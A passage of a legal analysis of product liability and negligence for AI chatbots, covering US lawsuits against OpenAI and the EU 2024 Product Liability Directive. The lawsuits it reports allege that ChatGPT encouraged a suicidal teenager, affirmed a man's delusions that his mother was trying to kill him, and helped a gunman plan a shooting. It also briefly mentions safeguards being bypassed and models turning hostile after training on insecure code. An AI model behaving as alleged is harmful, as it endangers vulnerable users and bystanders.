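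OpenAI argues in the alternative that if anything caused Adam Raine's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report copied by 1001rss, OpenAI relies on terms of use that require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protective measures.

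Misuse looks weak as a complete defence. Teenagers use chatbots in large numbers, and if OpenAI's system flagged Adam's messages for self-harm, as his parents allege, the company will struggle to show that his use was unforeseeable. The claim that he bypassed safeguards could be stronger, depending on how much effort it took, because a safeguard that a distressed teenager can get around in ordinary conversation may be evidence of a defect.

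Under a long-standing rule, OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that someone without his earlier suicidal thoughts would have come to no harm. But it can use that history to argue that he would have died without ChatGPT. The more than 100 referrals could support this argument, or the claim that the design was reasonably safe, but a jury would have to read them alongside whatever else the chatbot told him. If it encouraged him in the same conversations, the number of referrals would matter much less.

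Jurors could also assign part of the fault to Adam, though they would have to judge him by what they could reasonably expect of a 16-year-old. Comparing his fault with a defect in the chatbot is awkward, because his family argues that the chatbot helped produce the suicidal state of mind in which he acted.

None of these cases has been decided. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will turn on causation. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco has grown from 12 lawsuits to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still choosing lead lawyers for the claimants in August 2026.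 As of early December, there was no reported ruling on misuse, comparative fault or intervening acts in *Raine* or the other coordinated cases.

OpenAI may find it harder to argue in the newer cases that it could not have foreseen a suicide. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died six months later. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father's lawsuit alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

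### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that blame ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that the chatbot convinced Soelberg that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". About three weeks later, Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

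OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* while the state case went ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. The ruling allows both lawsuits to proceed but does not establish that ChatGPT caused either death.

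OpenAI's defences differ between the two estates. It can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT or was partly at fault for his own death, which could reduce any damages for his estate. It has no similar argument against the estate of his mother, Adams. She was not using ChatGPT when she died, had not agreed to its terms for these conversations, and had no way to correct what it was telling her son. OpenAI's best argument against her estate is that the killing was a superseding cause.

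Soelberg's alleged conversations would make that argument difficult. If a chatbot tells a delusional man that his mother is trying to kill him, violence against her is a fairly obvious danger. A court might see it differently if he had mentioned her only in passing and the chatbot had failed to detect that he was ill.

Even if OpenAI loses on superseding cause, it could pay less because Soelberg shares the blame. In California, a defendant owes only its own share of noneconomic damages, and this rule generally applies even when the other person at fault is a criminal. Most of an elderly victim's damages may be noneconomic, so her estate could receive little if the killer is assigned a large share of the blame. The European Union's 2024 Directive is more generous to bystanders because it does not reduce a company's liability to an injured person when a third person also contributed to the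 damage, though the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

### The Florida State University shooting

The victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University were also bystanders. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August 2026. A woman whose husband died in the attack has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

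OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. No decision on these arguments had been reported as of early December 2026.

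The argument about a duty to warn is a serious one in negligence law. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because violence is hard to predict. A chatbot company has a weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with a patient, though it may have a much fuller record of what they said.

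The same argument is less persuasive against a claim that ChatGPT's design was defective. That claim depends on whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence and whether a better design would have responded differently, not on what the company knew about this gunman. The victims would then have to prove that the different response would have prevented the shooting, which may be their hardest task if the gunman was determined and could have found the same information elsewhere.

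Oddly, Florida's rules on dividing damages could make a company owe a larger share of a victim's losses when someone else harmed her intentionally than when that person was merely careless. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own share of the victims' losses, apart from punitive damages, although the victims had done nothing wrong. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a shooting in a Wal-Mart car park, the Supreme Court of Florida held that a careless company cannot reduce its share by blaming someone who committed an intentional crime. The legislature changed this rule in 2023 for property owners, but not for manufacturers. If the rule applies to chatbots, a gunman's victim could recover a larger share of her losses from the chatbot's developer than a distracted driver's victim could from the carmaker.

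### Should developers pay for other people's crimes?

The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly allege that ChatGPT did not behave as it should. Someone can also use a model that behaves as it should to commit a crime, and a few scholars would hold the developer liable for that too. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into digital wallets and steal from them. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay the victims just for releasing a model that teaches well.

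His main objection is that strict liability would charge developers for all the harm their models do, while other people receive much of the benefit. Economists call benefits of this kind externalised. Suppose the programming tutor earns its developer $10 million a year, and its students and their employers gain another $50 million. A few students commit crimes that cost their victims $15 million, and no reasonable precaution would stop them. For society as a whole, the tutor is worth keeping:

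$10 million + $50 million − $15 million = $45 million

But a developer that had to pay for every crime would lose $5 million a year and withdraw the tutor. Under a negligence rule, the developer would keep the tutor running because releasing it was reasonable.

Strict liability could also make a model less helpful even if it stays on the market. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it has reason to make the model refuse many questions that would be better answered. Under negligence, he argues, the developer would pay only when giving the information was unjustified.

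The opposing view is that the developer should bear the loss because it is best placed to prevent or insure against it. An English judge made the fairness argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a hayrick. If the profits from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, he wrote, it is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The tutor's victims receive none of its benefits, and the thief has probably spent the money. The developer can spread the loss across its customers, as Traynor said of manufacturers.

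The economist and law professor Steven Shavell argues that governments should hold companies strictly liable and subsidise activities that benefit other people. Weil, who proposes strict liability for advanced AI, agrees. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about any particular answer. If the government gave the tutor's developer $50 million a year, the company could still save money by refusing to answer questions about medicines. Only a subsidy for specific answers in specific circumstances would correct that, and no government is likely to run one.

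That reply is convincing about subsidies, but Ramakrishnan's argument is weaker against strict product liability than against Weil's broader rule. The programming tutor is not defective, since a version that refused to teach programming would be useless, and a court weighing risks against benefits can count what students gain. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, because a malfunction usually suggests that the developer was careless. He finds liability without proof of fault plausible when a chatbot urges a delusional user to kill himself, but unjustified when a chatbot gives factual information to a lawyer who truthfully says he is researching AI liability and later uses the information to end his life.

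Insurance is only a limited answer, because to set a premium an insurer must estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Ramakrishnan argues that this is especially hard for a foundation model because people can misuse it in so many ways. Courts have had similar concerns about companies that make non-defective parts for other companies' dangerous products. But an insurer could cap what it pays or exclude certain losses, and setting premiums should get easier as claims accumulate. Victims may not find it any easier to insure themselves, since they know even less about the model.

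Prevention is the better argument for liability when a company runs the model on its own servers. Ramakrishnan says these companies can watch for suspicious patterns of use, check the age or profession of users who want certain capabilities, and cut off access. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but OpenAI could easily suspend the account, which the woman could not do herself.

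A company that ignores a warning like hers can be liable for negligence, so prevention alone does not justify making developers pay for crimes they could not have detected. Negligence also lets judges dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan wants judges to use such rulings to protect useful models, but not to excuse a developer that skips readily available monitoring and misses strong signs of a user's distress. However, a ruling of no duty can end a case before the victim sees any of the company's records.

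### Crimes that leave no record

The argument from prevention mostly no longer applies once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the decision to release them is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. But releasing them can also benefit others, as Ramakrishnan notes, because outside researchers can study the model's safety and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

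The removal of a model's safeguards is a well-known risk of releasing its weights, so the developer could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable. The developer's main protection is the lack of evidence. The lawsuits over Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams draw on conversations with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's servers. But if a thief uses a downloaded model, the only record may be on his computer, and he may delete it or never be caught. His victim might not learn that he used AI.

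Even a law that made developers pay for every crime committed with their models, regardless of fault or defects, would require the victim to show whose model was used, and statistical evidence would rarely identify it. In practice, liability would fall mainly on companies that host their models and keep records, even though these companies can do more to prevent misuse than a developer that has published its weights.

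## Do the European Union's new presumptions relieve the claimant?

An American claimant who cannot get a company's records may lose for lack of evidence. Under the European Union's 2024 Directive, if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. Article 10 adds presumptions for broken safety rules, obvious malfunctions, typical injuries and cases too complex to prove in the ordinary way. The Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court had applied these presumptions by early December.

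### The 1985 rules

Europe adopted strict product liability in 1985 with Directive 85/374/EEC. An injured person no longer had to prove negligence, but still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The Directive contained no presumptions in her favour and gave her no right to see the manufacturer's documents.

The Court of Justice of the European Union later made proof somewhat easier in two rulings that Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, even if nobody had shown that the individual device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, although scientists had not agreed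 on a link. But the Court did not let them treat a fixed list of facts as automatic proof. Under the 2024 Directive, judges must draw some inferences that they could previously reject.

The 1985 rules will matter for years, because they still govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. A chatbot released in 2025 stays under them unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product.

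### Software, information and damage

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this applies whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. The patient would therefore avoid the dispute over whether software is a product or a service, which has divided American courts.

The Directive also covers some models that a company never sells. A business that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and a product is "put into service" when a business first uses it in the Union without having marketed it. If a company in Paris used an unreleased model as a sales agent and the model's messages led to someone's injury, the injured person might have a claim that he would probably not have under American product liability law. It is less clear whether a safety test in a laboratory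 counts as use in the course of a commercial activity.

The fine-tuner's best argument on scope is that the recitals exclude information. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The fine-tuner could say that its chatbot also only gave bad health advice. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a columnist's advice exists apart from the paper it is printed on, while the chatbot's advice comes from running the software, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Still, the Court has not ruled on generated text, and companies will probably try the argument.

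Article 6 limits the kinds of damage a claimant can recover.

| Harm | Covered by the 2024 Directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's stroke and the cyclist's injuries | Yes |
| A depressive illness that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes, as medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| A clinic's records that an AI agent corrupts | No, because the clinic uses the data professionally |
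| 24,000 Swiss francs that an agent spends without permission | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A job application that a biased hiring tool rejects | No, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability |
| Hugging Face's costs after the break-in | No, because the injured person must be a human being |

An insurer that has paid for an injured person's treatment can take over her claim, as health insurers did in *Boston Scientific*. Other companies must rely on contracts or on national liability law, which the Directive leaves in place. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from AI agents. The Directive will not change that, though it would cover physical injury caused by a defective agent.

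The rules have become more generous to people with small losses. The 1985 Directive excluded the first 500 euros of property damage, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this deduction disappears.

### What the public is entitled to expect

Under article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not the patient's own expectations. This test resembles California's consumer expectations test, but it also protects the cyclist, since the public includes people who never use the chatbot.

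The clinic's notice would help the companies less than it might in the United States. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

Article 7 does not require the claimant to propose a safer design, though national judges may still look for one. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether a safer design was technically possible and reasonable. The patient's expert would therefore be wise to compare the model with a version trained on more conversations about anticoagulants. If the fine-tuner releases a better version after her stroke, that alone does not prove the old one was defective.

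Under article 7, the court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety, but only as one factor among several. The recitals go further and state that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Read literally, this would come close to liability without a defect for every learning system, but a recital cannot override an article. The point would matter little to the patient anyway, because her chatbot's weights were fixed before she asked her question.

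### Getting the companies' evidence

Under article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The stored conversation and the patient's medical records would probably be enough. She could then request the fine-tuner's safety tests, any complaints from other patients and the logs that identify the model.

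The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing. It can also require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form. American claimants already have broad rights to their opponents' documents, but in some European countries the disclosure duty is a large change. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

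Article 9 of the Directive provides for disclosure only between the parties to the lawsuit. If the patient sued the deployer alone, she could not use it to obtain the developer's training records, so she has a reason to sue all three companies. She can also obtain only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the fine-tuner deleted the old weights before anyone complained, it would have none to disclose, and the Directive contains no general duty to keep them. A company can also use Article 9 to request evidence from the patient if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

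The patient may most need permission to put her question to the model 10,000 times. Weights on a company's server are arguably evidence at its disposal, but the results of those tests do not exist yet. The recitals mention new documents that a company creates by compiling or classifying existing evidence, which falls short of running an experiment. National laws may differ even on compilation. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft let courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland's let courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence.

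### The presumptions of a defect

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. National law determines how convinced the court must be. An Irish judge asks whether a fact is more likely than not, roughly as an American court would. A German judge must be personally convinced and have no reasonable doubt, though absolute certainty is not required. A German patient whose claim is only 60 percent likely to be true would therefore normally lose.

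The presumptions lighten that burden only after the claimant has shown something else.

| What the court presumes | What the claimant must show first | Possible evidence in the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A disclosure order and the missing test results |
| Defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Missing logs that the law required |
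| Defect | An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The conversation and a doctor's testimony |
| Causation | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Studies of patients who stop taking anticoagulants |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | Repeated tests of the model and medical evidence |

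The presumption for withheld evidence gives companies a strong reason to comply with disclosure orders. If the fine-tuner has test results on stopping medicines and refuses a proper order to produce them, the patient no longer has to prove the defect. But she has to establish that the fine-tuner holds the evidence, which is hard if she doesn't know which tests it ran.

The patient can rely on a broken safety rule only if the rule applied to this chatbot. The recitals mention products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep such logs, but its high-risk rules have been postponed and do not apply yet. Until they do, she would need a rule from another law, perhaps the law on medical devices. A breach of a labelling rule would not help her if the rule had nothing to do with dangerous advice.

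The presumption for obvious malfunctions is the European counterpart of the malfunction doctrine, and the recitals' example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, matches Gladys Escola's case. The patient could argue that any doctor would recognise the chatbot's advice as dangerously wrong, but the recitals describe obvious malfunctions as cases in which the existence of a defect is "undisputed", and a fine-tuner would certainly dispute it. As under the malfunction doctrine, a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself would fit the rule better. The claimant must also demonstrate that the malfunction caused the damage, so the patient would have to prove that the advice caused her stroke before the court presumed a defect.

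Later claimants might need less help. Under the recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If that applies to software, one patient's successful claim could benefit everyone who received similar advice from the same version of the model.

### Is a stroke typical of a badly trained chatbot?

Once the patient has established the defect, the court must presume causation if her injury is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under the recitals, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. There may be few cases about chatbots, but doctors know that patients with an irregular heartbeat risk a stroke if they stop taking anticoagulants.

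Whether the presumption helps the patient depends largely on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is a tendency to tell patients to stop their tablets, a stroke is the kind of damage one would expect. The fine-tuner would prefer to call it a shortage of training data on one class of medicines, which could cause many kinds of mistake and has no typical injury. The patient's description, the first one, is better because article 7 concerns the safety of the product, and training data matters only through its effect on the answers.

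This presumption could decide her case. In the earlier example, she narrowly lost under the American standard because the two links in her chain of causation had probabilities of 75 percent and two-thirds, which multiply to exactly 50 percent. If a European court presumed the whole causal link, the fine-tuner would need evidence beyond these probabilities to show that she would have received the same advice anyway, that she would have had the stroke anyway, or that she stopped her tablets for another reason.

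Article 10 lets the defendant rebut every presumption but does not specify how strong the rebuttal evidence must be. A presumption normally stands until the defendant disproves it. However, the recital on complex cases describes the aim as easing the claimant's burden "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", so defendants may argue that they need only raise serious doubt. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle this.

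### Excessive difficulty and the meaning of "likely"

The presumption for complex cases comes closest to addressing the opacity of AI. The recitals name machine learning as a complex technology and mention cases in which a claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant must give the court reasons to think that proof is excessively difficult, but she need not prove the difficulty or explain which characteristics of the system cause it. The company can contest her account.

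The patient may find it hard to meet both conditions of this rule. To show that the model was likely to be defective, she needs something like the 10,000 tests. If the court gives her access and the tests produce a clear result, the fine-tuner can argue that proof was not excessively difficult. The presumption therefore helps most when she has enough evidence to make a defect likely but not enough to prove it, for example because the old weights are gone and only a few hundred logged answers survive.

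The Directive does not define "likely". The recitals contrast it with the usual national standard, which "often calls for a high degree of probability", so in Germany it must mean something less than that standard. If it means more than 50 percent, a German patient who proves her case to a probability of 60 percent could win by using the presumption. An Irish patient with the same evidence would gain nothing, because 60 percent already satisfies the ordinary Irish standard. The presumption would help Irish claimants only if courts read "likely" to include probabilities below one half, which stretches the word's ordinary meaning.

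Courts must also decide whether the patient has to show that the entire chain from the defect to the stroke is likely, or only that each link is. Her 50 percent for the entire chain may not be enough, but the individual links, at 75 percent and two-thirds, would each meet the test. The text refers to "a causal link" between the defect and the damage, which suggests the entire chain, though the recitals require only that the defect be "a likely cause".

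A presumption about complexity cannot settle how safe a health chatbot ought to be. If tests show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice 40 times in 10,000 and a better-trained model does so 10 times, the facts are clear. The court still has to decide whether the public is entitled to the safer model, and it cannot do that by calling the defect "likely".

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

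A manufacturer that loses on defect and causation can still escape liability under the development-risk defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than what the company knew, so a start-up's lack of safety researchers is no defence.

Under the 1985 Directive, the relevant moment was when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The 2024 Directive adds the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control. For a chatbot that a company hosts and can update, that period may last until the company withdraws it. If researchers publish a way to detect the problem six months after the chatbot's release, the company should no longer be able to rely on what people knew on the release date.

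A harder question is whether the company must have been able to discover the general danger or the particular fault. An English court faced this question under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but had no test to identify which. The court rejected the defence because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuner could not avoid liability by showing that nobody could have predicted this answer to this patient, because the industry knows that models sometimes give dangerous medical advice.

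The defence has more force when the type of failure is new. Few developers would have thought to check whether training a model on insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects before researchers reported that effect in 2025. A claimant could reply that the defect was already discoverable, because the developer would have found it by asking the finished model some ordinary questions.

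Article 18 allows countries to keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or to pass new ones that exclude it for specific categories of products if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. A government could in principle do so for medical AI, but few seem eager to. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary will limit it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A Finnish patient could therefore win a case that a German patient would lose, even though the Directive is supposed to give people the same protection across the EU.

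### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to accompany the new product rules. It applied to negligence claims, which can cover discrimination or financial loss if national law allows. It would have made these claims easier to prove for companies as well as individuals, and against businesses that use AI as well as those that make it.

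The proposal would still have required the claimant to prove the defendant's fault, so it would not have introduced strict liability. The court would have presumed fault only if the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. The claimant would also have had to prove that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, the court would have presumed that link unless the defendant disproved it. For systems outside the high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only where the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

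If an employer's AI tool rejects a job applicant, and she can prove that the employer carelessly fed it irrelevant or unrepresentative data, she may still be unable to show that the data affected her score. The proposal would have helped her with that step. The 2024 Directive does not help her, because she has suffered no harm to her health or property.

The proposal would also have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases to disclose it before the claimant sued. That might have prevented companies from deleting old weights, a problem that article 9 of the 2024 Directive largely does not address.

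The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify European law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay. Her comparison fits the 2024 Directive better than the withdrawn proposal, because the Directive already treats software as a product, like a charger. But she also wants a liability law to cover testing and development, where gaps do exist.

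Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act can require precautions and punish companies that neglect them, but it does not compensate the rejected applicant. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that, after the recent incidents with AI agents, several members see a gap in the protection of people and businesses in Europe when a company's experiments cause harm. The withdrawn proposal would have filled only part of this gap, because a business in Hugging Face's position could have used the presumption of causation but would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

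### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws. The deadline for doing so under the 2024 Directive is 9 December 2026, and many governments left the work late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

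Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on 8 October, and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into law. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994), in which an Italian woman tried to cancel an English course using a right from a directive that Italy had failed to implement in time. If a chatbot released in January 2027 harmed an Austrian patient and Austria still had no new law, she could ask the court to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. If that failed, she might have to claim damages from the Austrian state.

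Even member states that transpose the Directive on time may apply the presumptions differently. They are not supposed to adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive allows it. But Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more claimants use the presumption for complex cases. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Directive permits such wording.

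### Too little strict liability, or too much?

In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament proposed a rule more favorable to claimants than the 2024 Directive. Those who operate high-risk AI systems would pay for the harm these systems cause even without a defect, up to two million euros for a death or injury. The patient would not have to prove what was wrong with the model or how many errors the public must tolerate. The 8 people a year whom the invented chatbot injures despite its safeguard may get nothing under the Directive, but they could recover under Parliament's rule if the law classed the chatbot as high-risk. Claimants would have to prove causation under either rule, and that was the hardest part for the patient.

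German business groups think the Directive already goes too far. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister (2026), the Federation of German Industries objects that the new law upsets a balanced system, removes limits on liability and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce ask lawmakers to keep the disclosure rules fair to both sides. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), also pointed to the costs for manufacturers, particularly component makers.

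The fear of abusive lawsuits seems exaggerated. A claimant must show that her claim is plausible before she can see any documents, and courts can refuse excessive requests. In most European countries the loser also pays much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims far more than American practice does.

There is a more serious risk of overcharging companies through the presumption of causation. Recall Product A, which raised the number of injuries from 100 to 140 at a cost of $1 million each. Under the American standard of proof, its maker paid nothing. Suppose the product is defective and a German court accepts the injury as typical of the defect. The maker can show a 71 percent probability that the defect did not cause any particular claimant's injury. If the court requires it to disprove causation to the usual high standard, 71 percent is not enough, and it pays all 140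 people:

140 × $1 million = $140 million

That is three and a half times the $40 million of harm the product caused. A court could avoid this by treating an injury as typical only if the defect makes it much more common, or by accepting strong statistical evidence in rebuttal. The patient would still benefit, because stopping her tablets tripled her risk of a stroke. A claimant whose risk had risen by only 40 percent would lose, even though the defect injured 40 of the 140 people in her position.

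## Does liability without negligence make developers more careful?

A manufacturer that must pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, which is why Traynor expected strict liability to make products safer. A manufacturer that pays only when it is careless also has a reason to take care. In the earlier example, a $16 million safeguard cuts a chatbot's serious injuries from 20 a year to 8. The company would install it whether it had to pay for every injury or only for those it could reasonably have prevented. It would still pay for the remaining 8 injuries under strict liability, but under negligence the injured people would bear those losses.

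### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how carefully people do something (the level of care) from how much they do it (the level of activity). Under a negligence rule, a careful driver never pays for the pedestrians he injures, so he may drive on a whim even though every extra mile puts someone at risk. Under strict liability, he pays for those injuries however carefully he drives, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the expected harm.

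For a business, the effect works through prices. The 8 remaining injuries cost $16 million a year, or 16 cents for each of the chatbot's 100 million conversations. Suppose a conversation costs the company 50 cents to provide, including the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, the price in a competitive market is about 50 cents, so someone who values a conversation at 55 cents buys it even though its full cost is 66 cents. If the company must pay for every injury, the price rises to 66 cents and that person doesn't buy.

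Shavell points out that customers who know the risks will take them into account whatever the liability rule. But few patients could estimate how often a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, and even a well-informed patient might ignore the danger to other people, such as a cyclist. His model also assumes that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care and that lawsuits cost nothing. He proves that no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives when victims can also reduce the danger by doing less of an activity. For example, a patient who expected full compensation would have less reason to limit how often she relied on the chatbot.

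Under the risk-utility test, strict product liability would not produce the 66-cent price, because the 8 people injured despite the safeguard would recover nothing. To change the level of activity, the law would have to drop the defect requirement, as Weil and some recent bills propose.

### Can releasing a model be negligent?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which remain dangerous however careful people are. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that courts applying negligence law consider only whether a precaution was missing. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, no precaution was missing, so the developer is not liable for choosing to build the model.

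Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket creates a substantial risk somewhere, "it should not be played there at all". The cricket club won, but only because the risk was very small. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. A jury might add punitive damages against a developer that made this argument.

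This is a good answer for models that nobody should have released, but it does not refute Weil's argument, because many models will be worth releasing even though they injure some people. Their developers would not be negligent, would pay nothing for the remaining injuries, and would have no financial reason to consider the danger of adding another million users. Ramakrishnan concedes that courts seldom examine such choices in everyday activities. For example, few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops. Whether developers should bear the cost of those injuries depends partly on how much their models benefit other people.

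### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability gives a company less incentive to be careful when it cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety regimes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows what each regime would cost the developer if it were strictly liable but could lose no more than its assets.

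| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | **$60 million** | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

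The developer chooses the basic regime because the advanced one would cost another $40 million and save the developer only $25 million, though it would reduce expected harm to society by $1 billion. The other $975 million of that harm would fall on people whom the bankrupt developer could not compensate.

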